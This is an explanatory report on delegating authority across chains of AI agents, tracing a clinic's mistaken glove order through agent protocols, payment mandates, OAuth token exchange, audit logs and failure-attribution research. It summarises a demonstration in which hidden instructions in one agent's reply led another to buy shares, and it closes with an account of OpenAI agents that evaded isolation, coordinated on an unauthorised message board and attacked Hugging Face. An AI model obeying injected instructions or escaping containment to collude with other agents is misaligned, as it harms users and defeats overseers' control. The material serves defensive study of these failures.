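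The draft's caution is sensible because it prevents B from treating one "yes" as permission for everything that follows. But the buyer still can't tell from the protocol whether B has permission for only one order or also for a repeat order next week. AGNTCY proposes an approval that is tied to one task, one action and one resource, and expires when the task ends. It doesn't issue such approvals yet, nor has it connected its own approval system, which sends a notification to a person's device, to A2A's paused state.

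### The Model Context Protocol

Agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which originated at Anthropic. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes its purpose as connecting AI applications to tools, data and services. In the glove order, C might use MCP to query a product database, and B might use it to place the order through the supplier's purchasing system. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts both MCP and A2A, and an agent can use both.

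An MCP request includes the tool's name, so C's deployer can let C read the database but not change any prices. Most of the duties in a referral don't apply to this kind of tool call.

But the caller may not know what is behind a tool. A company could offer a tool called "case size" and have an agent answer the requests. The latest version of MCP may make such cases harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced its release on 28 July. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that, under an optional extension, a tool can respond with a reference to a task in progress instead of an immediate result. Such a task can also pause for more input, much as an A2A task can, so a slow tool and an agent look very similar to the caller.

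Anthropic says MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. This figure overstates the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Still, it measures activity, whereas A2A's figure of 150 organisations only counts supporters.

### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works as an extension to A2A, does have fields for what a buyer allows. Google announced it in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards that replace passwords. At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases that an agent makes while the buyer is absent. Two of the alliance's working groups are to continue developing the standard.

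AP2 records a buyer's authorisation in *mandates*, which are signed digital statements. A *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers the money and goes to the firms that process the payment. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase at one price.

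When the buyer is present, they authorise the closed mandates directly. If the buyer is away, the agent signs them with its own key, and the open mandates show that it may do so and within what limits. According to AP2, either the buyer or a trusted company that provides agents can sign the open mandates.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a buyer can set on a payment, including the payee, the price, the payment method and, for repeated purchases, a total budget. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds limits on merchants and goods.

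1. The clinic signs an open payment mandate that lets B spend at most $5,000, and an open checkout mandate for gloves.
2. B asks C for the case size, receives the answer 10, and asks the supplier for 40 cases.
3. The supplier signs the details of the checkout, which come to $36,000.
4. B signs the closed mandates for this checkout and sends them on, together with the clinic's limits.
5. The firms that process the payment compare $36,000 with $5,000 and refuse.

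The clinic has no gloves yet, but it has kept its money.

A price limit doesn't catch an error that makes the order smaller. If C had answered that a case holds 400 boxes, B would have ordered one case, and the clinic would have received 100 boxes for $900, well within the limit. A limit on the goods might have caught the mistake, but only if the clinic and the supplier counted gloves in the same unit. AP2 leaves the details of the checkout to other standards, and the number of boxes per case would have to appear in those details.

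The mandates are also useful evidence in a dispute. Under the UCP, a related standard for online shopping, the buyer's side signs over the merchant's signature, so neither side can later change the terms without detection. The clinic could prove that B bought 40 cases, but it would still have to find out why, because neither mandate includes C's answer.

AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer, the payment processor and the "orchestration layer" as parties that could be accountable for an incorrect transaction. AP2 provides an audit trail to help resolve disputes. The trail makes it easier to establish what each party signed, but the parties still need contracts or a court to decide who bears the loss.

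There is also little evidence that companies use AP2 in production, although the Linux Foundation counted more than 60 organisations supporting it in April 2026. Lumar, a company that assesses how ready websites are for agents, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" in July and knew of no verified production use by a third party.

### The protocols as referral forms

The table below compares A2A 1.0 and AP2 with the contents of a good referral. "Optional" means the protocol defines a place for the information but the sender may leave it out. "Absent" means the sender would have to use free text or general-purpose metadata, or agree on an extension.

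| Content of a good referral | A2A 1.0 | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Required, but in any form, with no field for the skill wanted | Required: the closed mandates identify one purchase |
| Relevant background | Optional: references to earlier tasks | Absent |
| Limits | Absent | Optional: price, budget, payee, payment method, merchant and goods |
| Who decides | Absent | Required: the closed mandates show whether the buyer or the agent authorised the purchase |
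| Who is responsible | Absent, though the agent card may name the provider | Absent |
| Duty to report back | Required: a direct reply, or a task with a status | Required in a receipt: the result, the issuer, the time and a reference to the mandate |
| Disclosure of further delegation | Absent | Absent for advice such as C's |

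## Passing on limited authority

In software, authority usually takes the form of a *credential*, signed data that an agent presents to prove it may do something. A payment system can enforce the clinic's $5,000 ceiling if the credential contains it, as with AP2's mandates. Keeping the limit attached is harder when one agent passes work to another. Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed.

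### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes, with a few details changed, how a program at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, overwrote the company's billing records in the late 1970s. The program was a compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run. It had permission to write to any file in its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One customer named the billing file, which was in the compiler's folder. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the change.

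Hardy calls such a program a *confused deputy*. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own folder permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, a credential that both identifies a thing and permits its use. A customer who wants debugging notes hands the compiler a capability for the file where they should go. Nobody can hand over a capability for the billing file without already having one. Hardy had a commercial interest in this solution because his employer made an operating system based on capabilities, but his diagnosis holds regardless of the operating system.

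B could easily be a confused deputy. Suppose B buys for dozens of customers through one account with the glove supplier, and the account has a credit limit of $50,000. The supplier sees that the $36,000 order is within the limit and ships the gloves. B has used authority it really held, although the clinic never allowed anyone to spend that much. If the supplier had required a credential from the clinic for this order, it would have checked the price against the clinic's $5,000 limit.

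*Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a more recent case involving two AI agents. In a demonstration by security researchers at Unit 42, a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent sent back the news with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares. The user saw only the news. Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, concludes that each agent in a chain should have narrower permissions than the one before. That is good advice in general, but it wouldn't have prevented this trade, because the assistant used its own permission to trade. Kolhe also recommends asking the user to approve sensitive actions through a channel that the agents can't reach, which would have been more likely to stop the trade.

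### Exchanging one token for another

When someone lets a calendar app read their flight bookings, the two services often use a standard called OAuth. The app receives a *token*, a credential that permits certain actions, so the user doesn't have to share a password. In a chain of agents, each agent needs its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how to get one. The IETF published it as RFC 8693 in January 2020. In the glove order, the exchange could work like this.

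1. B sends a *subject token*, which represents the clinic, to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens.
2. B can add an *actor token*, which represents B itself.
3. B names the system where it wants to use the new token, here the supplier's ordering system, and the permissions it wants.
4. The server checks the tokens against its own policy. The clinic's token may include a "may_act" entry naming an agent that is allowed to act for the clinic.
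5. The server issues a new token for the supplier.

If B sends only the clinic's token, the result is *impersonation*, and the supplier can't tell B from the clinic. If B sends both tokens, the server can issue one that identifies the clinic as the subject and has an entry called "act" that identifies B as the acting party. This is much better for accountability because the supplier's records will show that an agent placed the order. But the standard doesn't require the server to issue this kind of token.

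If A went through the same exchange before B did, the server can nest A's "act" entry inside B's. Longer chains nest more deeply, with the earliest agent's entry innermost.

| Entry in B's token | Content in the glove order | May the supplier use it to decide on access? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The clinic | Yes |
| Audience | The supplier's ordering system | Yes |
| Expiry | One hour after issue | Yes |
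| Scope | Place orders | Yes |
| Current actor | B | Yes |
| Earlier actor | A | No |

The "No" for A comes from an explicit rule that a service must base its decision only on the token's main entries and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the supplier has banned A for fraud, for example, it can't refuse B's order just because A is listed as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues don't give a reason for the rule. A plausible one is that the authorisation server has already had the chance to consider A when deciding whether to give B a token, and that the supplier would otherwise have to assess every agent that might appear in a token's history.

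The nested entries also contain too little information to support much of a decision, because they identify the earlier agents but omit the limits and expiry dates that applied to them. The clinic's ceiling therefore protects the clinic only if the server copies it into the main part of each new token. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting a token's scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, but they don't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. Scopes are also text labels that each service defines differently, so a $5,000 ceiling would need a label, or an extra entry, that the supplier's system can interpret.

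At least two groups are trying to improve the list of actors. In the April version of *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues point out that the 2020 standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate a chain from one exchange to the next. The June version, by Prasad and colleagues, sets out six alternative sets of rules for doing so and expires on 17 December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for "act" across several kinds of token, and a way to classify the actors. Its expiry date was 1 November 2026. Individuals submitted both drafts to the IETF in the hope that they will become standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so neither has the standing of the 2020 document.

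### Who the agent belongs to

A token that names B is of little use if nobody knows whose agent B is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose using three tokens to establish this. The *user's ID token* is the kind people already use to log in to a website through Google. The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, the *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when that permission expires and how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. A service that checks all three can confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, identify the person the agent is acting for and determine whether that person allowed the action.

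South and colleagues also give an example of delegation between agents, in which a project management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes the limits in ordinary language. Bob replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or Alice approves it. In the glove order, this step would have required B to write down what it thought it was allowed to do before spending anything. Somebody would still have to read the list of permissions, but a missing price limit is easier to notice in a short list than in a message that doesn't mention price.

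Logging in through Google makes the whole arrangement depend on Google. An alternative is the *verifiable credential*, a signed statement that an agent can carry and show to anyone. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, use verifiable credentials to tie each agent to an accountable owner. The owner might sign a credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. A digital wallet then carries out a trade only if it passes four tests:

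- The person who signed the credential owns the agent.
- The credential covers this kind of action.
- The current time is between the two dates.
- The owner has not revoked the credential.

Their proposal also records a fingerprint of the agent's model and measurements such as its response time and refusal rate. These records are meant to catch a deployer that quietly swaps the model behind a trusted credential. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the new model behaves differently enough to change the measurements.

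Under the ownership test, the clinic in the glove order can authorise A, which it runs, but can't give B a credential that would pass, because it doesn't own B. B's deployer could issue one, but it would carry the deployer's spending limit rather than the clinic's, and B would be a confused deputy again. It is also unclear how much an owner's identifier establishes. Ramil and colleagues allow identifiers as simple as an email address or a code generated from a cryptographic key. Either can show that two actions came from the same owner, but the clinic would also want to know the owner's legal name and whether the owner has $32,400.

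### Six kinds of delegation

OAuth treats permission mainly as a list of things an application may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), two researchers at Huawei, argue in *Overlaying Governance* that delegation between agents is more like a contract with terms, and they distinguish six kinds. The glove examples in the table are new.

| Kind of delegation | Rule | In the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent can do anything the delegator can | B can buy whatever the clinic can |
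| Scoped | Only certain actions or resources | B can buy only gloves |
| Conditional | Only while some condition holds | B can order only if the supplier accepts returns |
| Depth-bounded | The agent can pass authority on, but only a set number of times | With a limit of zero, B can't let another agent place the order |
| Time-limited | Only until, or only after, a set time | B's permission ends on Friday |
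| Group-approved | Several people must agree | Two of the clinic's three managers must sign |

Full delegation amounts to impersonation, and the other five can be combined. A depth limit of zero would not have stopped B from asking C about case sizes, because C did not place an order or use any of the clinic's authority. C's wrong answer reached the order as advice, which rules about authority do not control.

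Ibrahim and Li's system keeps a live map of who has delegated what to whom. When an agent tries to open a document, the system looks for a chain of valid delegations leading back to a person who may open it. The agent must also have an active session in the right part of the organisation. Ibrahim and Li prove that, if the map is well formed, no agent can get access without meeting both conditions. Their core model does not include depth limits or group approval, but they sketch how to add them.

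The proof assumes a central system that every agent can reach. One company could set that up for its own agents fairly easily. The clinic, B's deployer and C's deployer would first have to agree on who runs it, and the firm that ran it would learn a lot about the others' business.

### Narrowing a credential

*Attenuation* is the rule that a delegatee may receive only part of the delegator's authority. With an ordinary OAuth token, an agent that wants to pass on less authority has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token. Kolhe describes two newer formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder narrow a token without contacting the server. The holder adds a signed restriction, and later holders can add more restrictions but can't remove any.

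For spending limits, the effective limit is then the lowest one in the chain:

effective limit = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

If the clinic sets a spending limit of $5,000 and A adds a limit of $4,000, B can spend at most $4,000. If B tries to give the next agent $50,000, that agent can still spend only $4,000. No agent can raise the limit, even if it is careless or an attacker has taken control of it, so the clinic doesn't have to trust every agent in the chain.

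But the formula applies to each order separately. A case of gloves costs $900, so B could order five cases for $4,500 and stay under the original $5,000 limit. If it did this eight times, the clinic would receive all 40 cases and owe $36,000. Likewise, if A gave copies of its credential to two agents, each could spend $5,000. To limit total spending, somebody has to keep a running count that every seller consults, and a credential that sellers can check offline doesn't provide one.

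Kolhe wrote in March 2026 that no major identity provider directly supported Macaroons or Biscuits, though Okta could presumably add support. Kolhe also quotes guidance from the OpenID Foundation, the body behind a widely used login standard. The guidance lists attenuation across delegation chains among the challenges that "multiply exponentially" when agents delegate repeatedly. The quoted passages don't set a technical rule for solving this problem.

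### Where the $5,000 limit has to be

If the clinic writes "spend at most $5,000" only in A's instructions, the limit never reaches B or the payment system unless A passes it on. Even if A had bought the gloves itself, the limit would have depended on A following its instructions. South and colleagues make the same point about a traveller who gives an agent a credit card number and a budget. The agent may misread the budget, or a malicious web page may cause the agent to ignore it. They recommend that the booking service hold the card and enforce the limit.

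| Where the clinic puts the limit | What happens to the $36,000 order |
|---|---|
| Only in A's instructions | It goes through |
| In the text of A's request to B | B may notice the conflict, or may not |
| In the credential, but the payment system doesn't check it | It goes through |
| In the credential, and the payment system checks it | The payment system refuses it |

Before a payment system can refuse the order, someone has to turn the clinic's ordinary sentence into a limit that the system can read. South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the formal rule and a person approve it. Checking one figure is easy, but people may miss mistakes in a long list of permissions. Restricting resources, such as a bank account or a folder, is also much easier than describing an open-ended task. South and colleagues advise enforcing limits on resources strictly and treating instructions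 in ordinary language as guidance.

### A valid order for the wrong gloves

Now suppose B orders 400 boxes of food-handling gloves at $12.25 a box, $4,900 in total. The clinic needed examination gloves and can't use these. The payment system still correctly approves the order, because the credential is genuine, names the clinic and B, and hasn't expired, and the total is under $5,000.

If the clinic had added the product code for examination gloves to the credential, and the supplier's system had checked it, the order would have failed. B might still have bought the right product in the wrong size. Each extra restriction catches only mistakes that somebody anticipated. If the clinic had specified the product, size, brand, supplier and delivery date, B would have had almost nothing to decide, and the clinic could have used an ordinary ordering program instead.

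A credential from the clinic proves that B was allowed to buy but, unlike a medical licence, it is not evidence that B is competent. B's deployer may even cite the clinic's signature in its own defence, since it shows that the clinic authorised a $4,900 purchase of gloves. But the clinic asked for examination gloves, and whether B did the job properly depends on whether what arrived matches that request.

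### Cancelling a permission along the chain

If the clinic discovers a problem at 10:00, it will want to cancel everyone's authority at once, but OAuth token exchange doesn't guarantee that it can. Under the 2020 standard by Jones and colleagues, exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If B received a one-hour token at 9:55 and the clinic revokes A's token at 10:00, B may still be able to place orders until 10:55. Particular systems can pass the cancellation on, but the standard doesn't require them to.

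Shorter token lifetimes reduce the danger. One example in the standard uses a token that lasts 60 seconds, which would leave B with at most a minute of access. But with such tokens, an agent that needed continuous access for four hours would need 240 of them, and an outage at the authorisation server would stop its work within a minute.

In Ibrahim and Li's system, the clinic could remove its link to A, and B would then fail its next check unless another valid chain connected B to the clinic. This works only if every service consults the live map before each action. Credentials that sellers can check offline avoid this requirement, but a seller that contacts nobody won't learn of a cancellation.

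Ramil and colleagues' system records revocations on a blockchain, which takes time to settle, so an agent could complete a trade before the owner's revocation takes effect. They would make large transactions wait longer than the network's maximum expected delay, so that a revocation submitted before the wait begins is certain to take effect before the trade does. A short wait does no harm when an agent is buying gloves, but it would be more of a nuisance when an agent is trading shares.

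None of these methods cancels an order that the supplier has already accepted. By the time the clinic sees 4,000 boxes on its loading dock, B's permission to order has probably expired.

### The cost in privacy and time

A credential that records the whole chain of delegation also reveals that chain to anyone who reads it. The supplier might learn which firms work for the clinic, and B's deployer might not want its customers to see whom it relies on. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose can also include a summary of what the agent is trying to do. The summary is harmless when the clinic orders gloves, but if the clinic orders a rare drug, it could reveal a patient's illness to every firm that reads the token.

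Jones and colleagues require encrypted connections and advise including as little personal information as possible, sometimes only a pseudonym for the user. Prasad and colleagues' draft has options for disclosing the full chain, part of it, or only the actor. Hiding the names protects the firms' business relationships but makes it harder for the clinic to find out whom to ask when an order goes wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to let an investigator or court obtain names that the supplier can't see, though the firms would have to trust whoever kept the names.

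Relying on a login provider creates a separate privacy problem. If an agent uses Google to prove whom it works for, Google can see which services the agent visits and build a profile of the clinic's business. Verifiable credentials avoid much of this, because the agent can show only the facts a service needs without going through one provider each time. South and colleagues note that the older login systems have better-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens, and expect a mixture of the two approaches to be the most practical.

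The checks take very little time. Ibrahim and Li tested theirs on artificial data resembling Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. Even in the largest case, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, far less time than a language model usually takes to write a sentence. Adding the agent rules made the average check take up to 2.2 times as long, because a few checks were much slower than the rest.

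People are likely to cause most of the delay. South and colleagues compare the process with setting up a new email program, where the user must log in to one service after another. A clinic whose agents deal with 30 suppliers might have to authorise them 30 times, and staff who tire of this will be tempted to grant a single permission that covers everything.

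## Records of a chain and finding which agent failed

A credential shows what an agent had permission to do, but the clinic needs a record to find out what it did. Reid and colleagues distinguish *causal attribution*, finding the agent that caused an outcome, from *principal attribution*, finding who authorised the agent's action. Credentials help mainly with principal attribution. Causal attribution is harder because each agent holds only part of the information an investigator needs. Reid and colleagues consider both tractable when one organisation runs all the agents, but the clinic runs only agent A.

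### What the record has to contain

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, sets out five conditions that a record must meet to support a defensible verdict on an agent's action. If a record fails any of them, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. The glove examples in the table are new.

| Condition | Question it answers | What the glove order's record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | C's answer of 10, B's order for 40 cases and the $36,000 total |
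| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Whether B asked anyone else, tried again or sought approval |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The details that each of the clinic's rules refers to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The links from the order back through B and A to the clinic |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later editing by any of the three firms |

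A log that lists every action is still useless if it omits the necessary details. If B's log records only that B asked C a question, received an answer and placed an order, it leaves out the 10, the 40 cases and the price. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many actions appear in the record and how many of the necessary details are recorded for each one.

A log should show what led up to an action, because the same action can follow from very different conduct. Suppose B had first asked another agent, received the correct answer of 100, and then asked C and used C's answer of 10 instead. A log that showed only the question to C would make this look like a simple mistake. Current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as separate phases. Even a fairly good log can be ambiguous. If it shows no approval, either nobody approved the order or nobody recorded the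 approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

### One missing field

Suppose the clinic has three rules for purchases. The total must not exceed $5,000, the pack size must come from the supplier's own listing, and one of the clinic's buyers must approve the order. The purchase order shows a total of $36,000, so it broke the spending rule. But it gives no source for the pack size and has no space for an approval, so an investigator can't tell whether B followed the other two rules. Nian and colleagues call such rules *undecidable* from the record.

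Nian and colleagues also prove a small result about this. Let F be the set of fields that an investigator needs in order to check a rule. A rule is decidable only if the record includes all of F, so if any field in F is missing from every recorded step that bears on the rule, the rule is undecidable, no matter how many events the log contains. They say the result is not deep, but it has large practical consequences. If B's software has no field for approvals and no other trace of one survives, an investigator with ten million log entries still cannot tell whether anyone approved the order.

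The result applies to rules that software can check mechanically. How to make a rule like "Buy gloves that suit the clinic" checkable in this way is an open question.

### How much of the chain survives

Two measures describe how well a record preserves responsibility. For each action, Nian and colleagues list everyone in the chain, from the agent that acted back to the principal. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which the record preserves the whole list. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of names an investigator can recover, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap.

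Suppose the clinic has A's log and the purchase order, but B's and C's deployers kept nothing else.

| Action | Full chain | Names recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A asks B to buy gloves | A, clinic | 2 of 2 |
| B asks C for the case size | B, A, clinic | 0 of 3 |
| C answers 10 | C, B, A, clinic | 0 of 4 |
| B places the order | B, A, clinic | 1 of 3 |

Only one action in four has a complete chain, so attribution completeness is 25%. The average depth is (2 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 names, compared with 3 for a perfect record. If the purchase order had one extra field, the identifier of A's task, an investigator could match the order with A's log and recover all three names for it. Completeness would rise to 50% and average depth to 1.25, though C would still be missing.

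Because the count stops at the first gap, a purchase order marked "for the clinic" that doesn't mention A would score only 1. A supplier trying to collect its money might find the clinic's name more useful than A's. The measures also require knowing the true chain. They suit a test in which researchers set up the chain, but in a real dispute people are usually arguing about what the true chain was.

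### Four levels of protection

The clinic's complaint gives C's deployer a reason to change "10" to "100" in its log. Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they resist this kind of editing.

| Level | Protection | If C's deployer edits its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody can detect the change |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic check would expose the change |
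| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before | The later fingerprints no longer match |
| 3 | Signed: entries or batches carry digital signatures | An outsider can detect the change without relying on C's system |

Level 2 is weaker when one firm keeps the whole log, because that firm could edit an entry and then recalculate every later fingerprint. To notice, someone outside the firm would need a copy of a fingerprint from before the edit. Signing solves this only if it happens promptly and C's deployer can't sign a replacement. If C's deployer signs a week later, the signature shows that the log hasn't changed since then, but not that it was accurate when signed. A signed log can still contain a wrong number, as any attestation can.

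Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed made tampering detectable, and none met all five conditions.

### What the three tests show

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools they developed. They scanned the code of six open-source projects, including the software-writing agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to see whether public agent software meets basic requirements. The scan reported 617 security problems, 269 of them (44%) critical. About 64% involved tools that accepted input from a language model without validating it.

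The argument is that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not test whether anyone could reconstruct a delegated call in any of the six projects. The count may also be too high, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms. Most of these reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the false-alarm rate may be quite different for the six projects.

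The next test measured how much good records would slow agents down. A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also signs a record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so hardly anyone would notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

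Recording tool calls therefore adds little overhead. But Aegis reliably records only the agent that makes the call and its current session, not the full chain of delegation behind the call. The clinic would have an excellent record of B's order, but possibly no sign that A had asked for it.

The last test examined a method that investigators can use without logs. As each agent writes, software slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later use these patterns to infer which agent wrote which part of the text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on naming the agents, while other methods scored at most 4.2%.

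This is better than no evidence, but it would be a weak basis for a $32,400 claim. It also suits long texts much better than the glove order, because an answer of "10" is too short to carry a statistical pattern. C's deployer would also have had to adopt the method beforehand.

Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system. They also list several unsolved problems. The one that matters most to the clinic is how several firms that each hold part of a record can reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record. Detailed records can also conflict with privacy rules, which often require firms to keep as little personal data as possible.

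### A score for responsibility

Even with a complete record, an investigator still has to decide how much each agent's conduct mattered. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define a *degree of responsibility* for this. An act is decisive if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. For any act that was a cause of the outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

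Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. An act that was not a cause scores 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

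Suppose B sends its order for 40 cases to two checking agents, D and E, and both miss the mistake. Their scores depend on B's rule for cancelling an order.

- **B cancels if either agent objects.** D could have saved the clinic by objecting, and so could E. For each of them k is 0, so each scores 1.
- **B cancels only if both object.** An objection from D alone would have changed nothing, because E had approved the order. D's decision becomes decisive only if E's also changes, so k is 1 and D scores 1/2. The same is true of E.

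D and E can both score 1 because the scores are not shares of a fixed total. In the original glove order, without D and E, C's wrong answer and B's failure to check it each score 1. So does A's failure to pass on the ceiling, if the payment system would have enforced it. The clinic's decision to buy gloves also scores 1, because there would have been no order without it, even though nobody would blame the clinic for wanting gloves. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, which might help to separate an ordinary purchase from a failure to check.

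The scores are useful for designing a chain. If ten checkers must all object before B cancels, each scores 1/10 when all ten miss the mistake. A deployer could therefore add checkers and appear more careful while leaving each checker with less responsibility, which is an example of the problem of many hands. If one objection is enough to make B cancel, every checker scores 1 however many there are.

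### What an agent could have known

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a *degree of blame*, the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent thought possible before it acted, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. They give the example of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

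Suppose B has good reason to think that 2% of answers from agents it doesn't know are wrong in the way C's was. If B accepts such an answer without checking, its degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, even though its degree of responsibility turns out to be 1. That low degree of blame would be a weak excuse for B's deployer, because the expected loss was 2% of $32,400, or $648, and looking up the supplier's listing would have cost far less.

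The clinic's lawyer could also argue that B should have looked up the case size and would then have known that the order was wrong. On that basis B's blame is 1. The formula doesn't specify whether to consider what someone knew beforehand, what they should have known, or what they know afterwards, and Chockler and Halpern point out that legal theories differ on this.

The formula also leaves out intentions and the alternatives available to whoever acted, so Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a measure of moral guilt. It doesn't determine who pays for the harm either. They note that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another person also caused the harm.

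### Naming the agent and the step

To calculate these scores, an investigator has to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which a log doesn't record. Since 2025, several groups have tried to build software that reads the log of a failed task and identifies the fault directly.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, introduced a test for such software called Who&When. It consists of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by people and others generated by algorithms, with notes on what went wrong. The software has to identify the agent most responsible for the failure and the step where the error occurred. This is more specific than the Berkeley taxonomy, which sorts failures by type.

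Who&When assumes that each failure has one main culprit. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) makes a similar assumption and defines the *decisive error* as the action after which failure is inevitable. The definition works well if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, but it is harder to apply to the glove order. C's wrong answer did not make the loss inevitable, because B could still have checked it, so the decisive error was B's order to a supplier that refuses returns. But if B never checks such answers, the loss became inevitable as soon as C replied. The choice between B and C depends on whether the investigator takes B's carelessness as given.

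Researchers began to relax the assumption in 2026. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several plausible explanations, partly because there may be more than one correct way to do the task. Software lists possible faulty steps, with a reason for each, and the paper compares the list with human experts' judgements. In the gloves example, a good answer might list C's wrong number, B's unchecked order and A's missing ceiling. *ASCon* (August 2026) also allows for several faulty agents and matches each one with its faulty steps and kinds of failure.

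These newer versions of the task suit agent chains better, because an investigator who must name a single agent will excuse any others that were also at fault. The newer versions also make accuracy scores harder to interpret. A program that names C when the official answer is B may have made a mistake, or it may have found another real fault.

Errors also become harder to trace as they spread. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a small early error can set off a series of failures that hide the original cause. By the time the clinic is arguing with the supplier about returns, most of the log will be about shipping and refunds rather than the original error.

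A more convincing approach is to change one step and run the task again. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing multi-agent systems, says a system called DoVer does this to test suspected causes. In the glove order, an investigator could replace C's answer with 100 and see whether B then ordered four cases. Another run could leave C's answer at 10 but make B look up the listing. Either change alone would probably prevent the loss, which would confirm that both steps mattered.

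A developer can easily rerun a task when testing its own agents, but the clinic would need B's and C's deployers to cooperate, preserve the same versions of their agents and provide a simulated supplier so that the test didn't buy more gloves. Language models can also respond differently to the same request, so one successful rerun proves little.

*Dittany* itself concentrates on repair. It compares the results a task still needs with the work already done and the agents still working, to determine whether to wait or change the plan. While a task is still running, this could be more useful than identifying the agent at fault, but it doesn't establish whom the clinic can claim from after the gloves arrive.

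### Twelve hundred agents with no one in charge

Failures don't always follow a chain of delegation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

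On 26 August, OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The most detailed independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked on it with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, questioned its researchers, and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, but they did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

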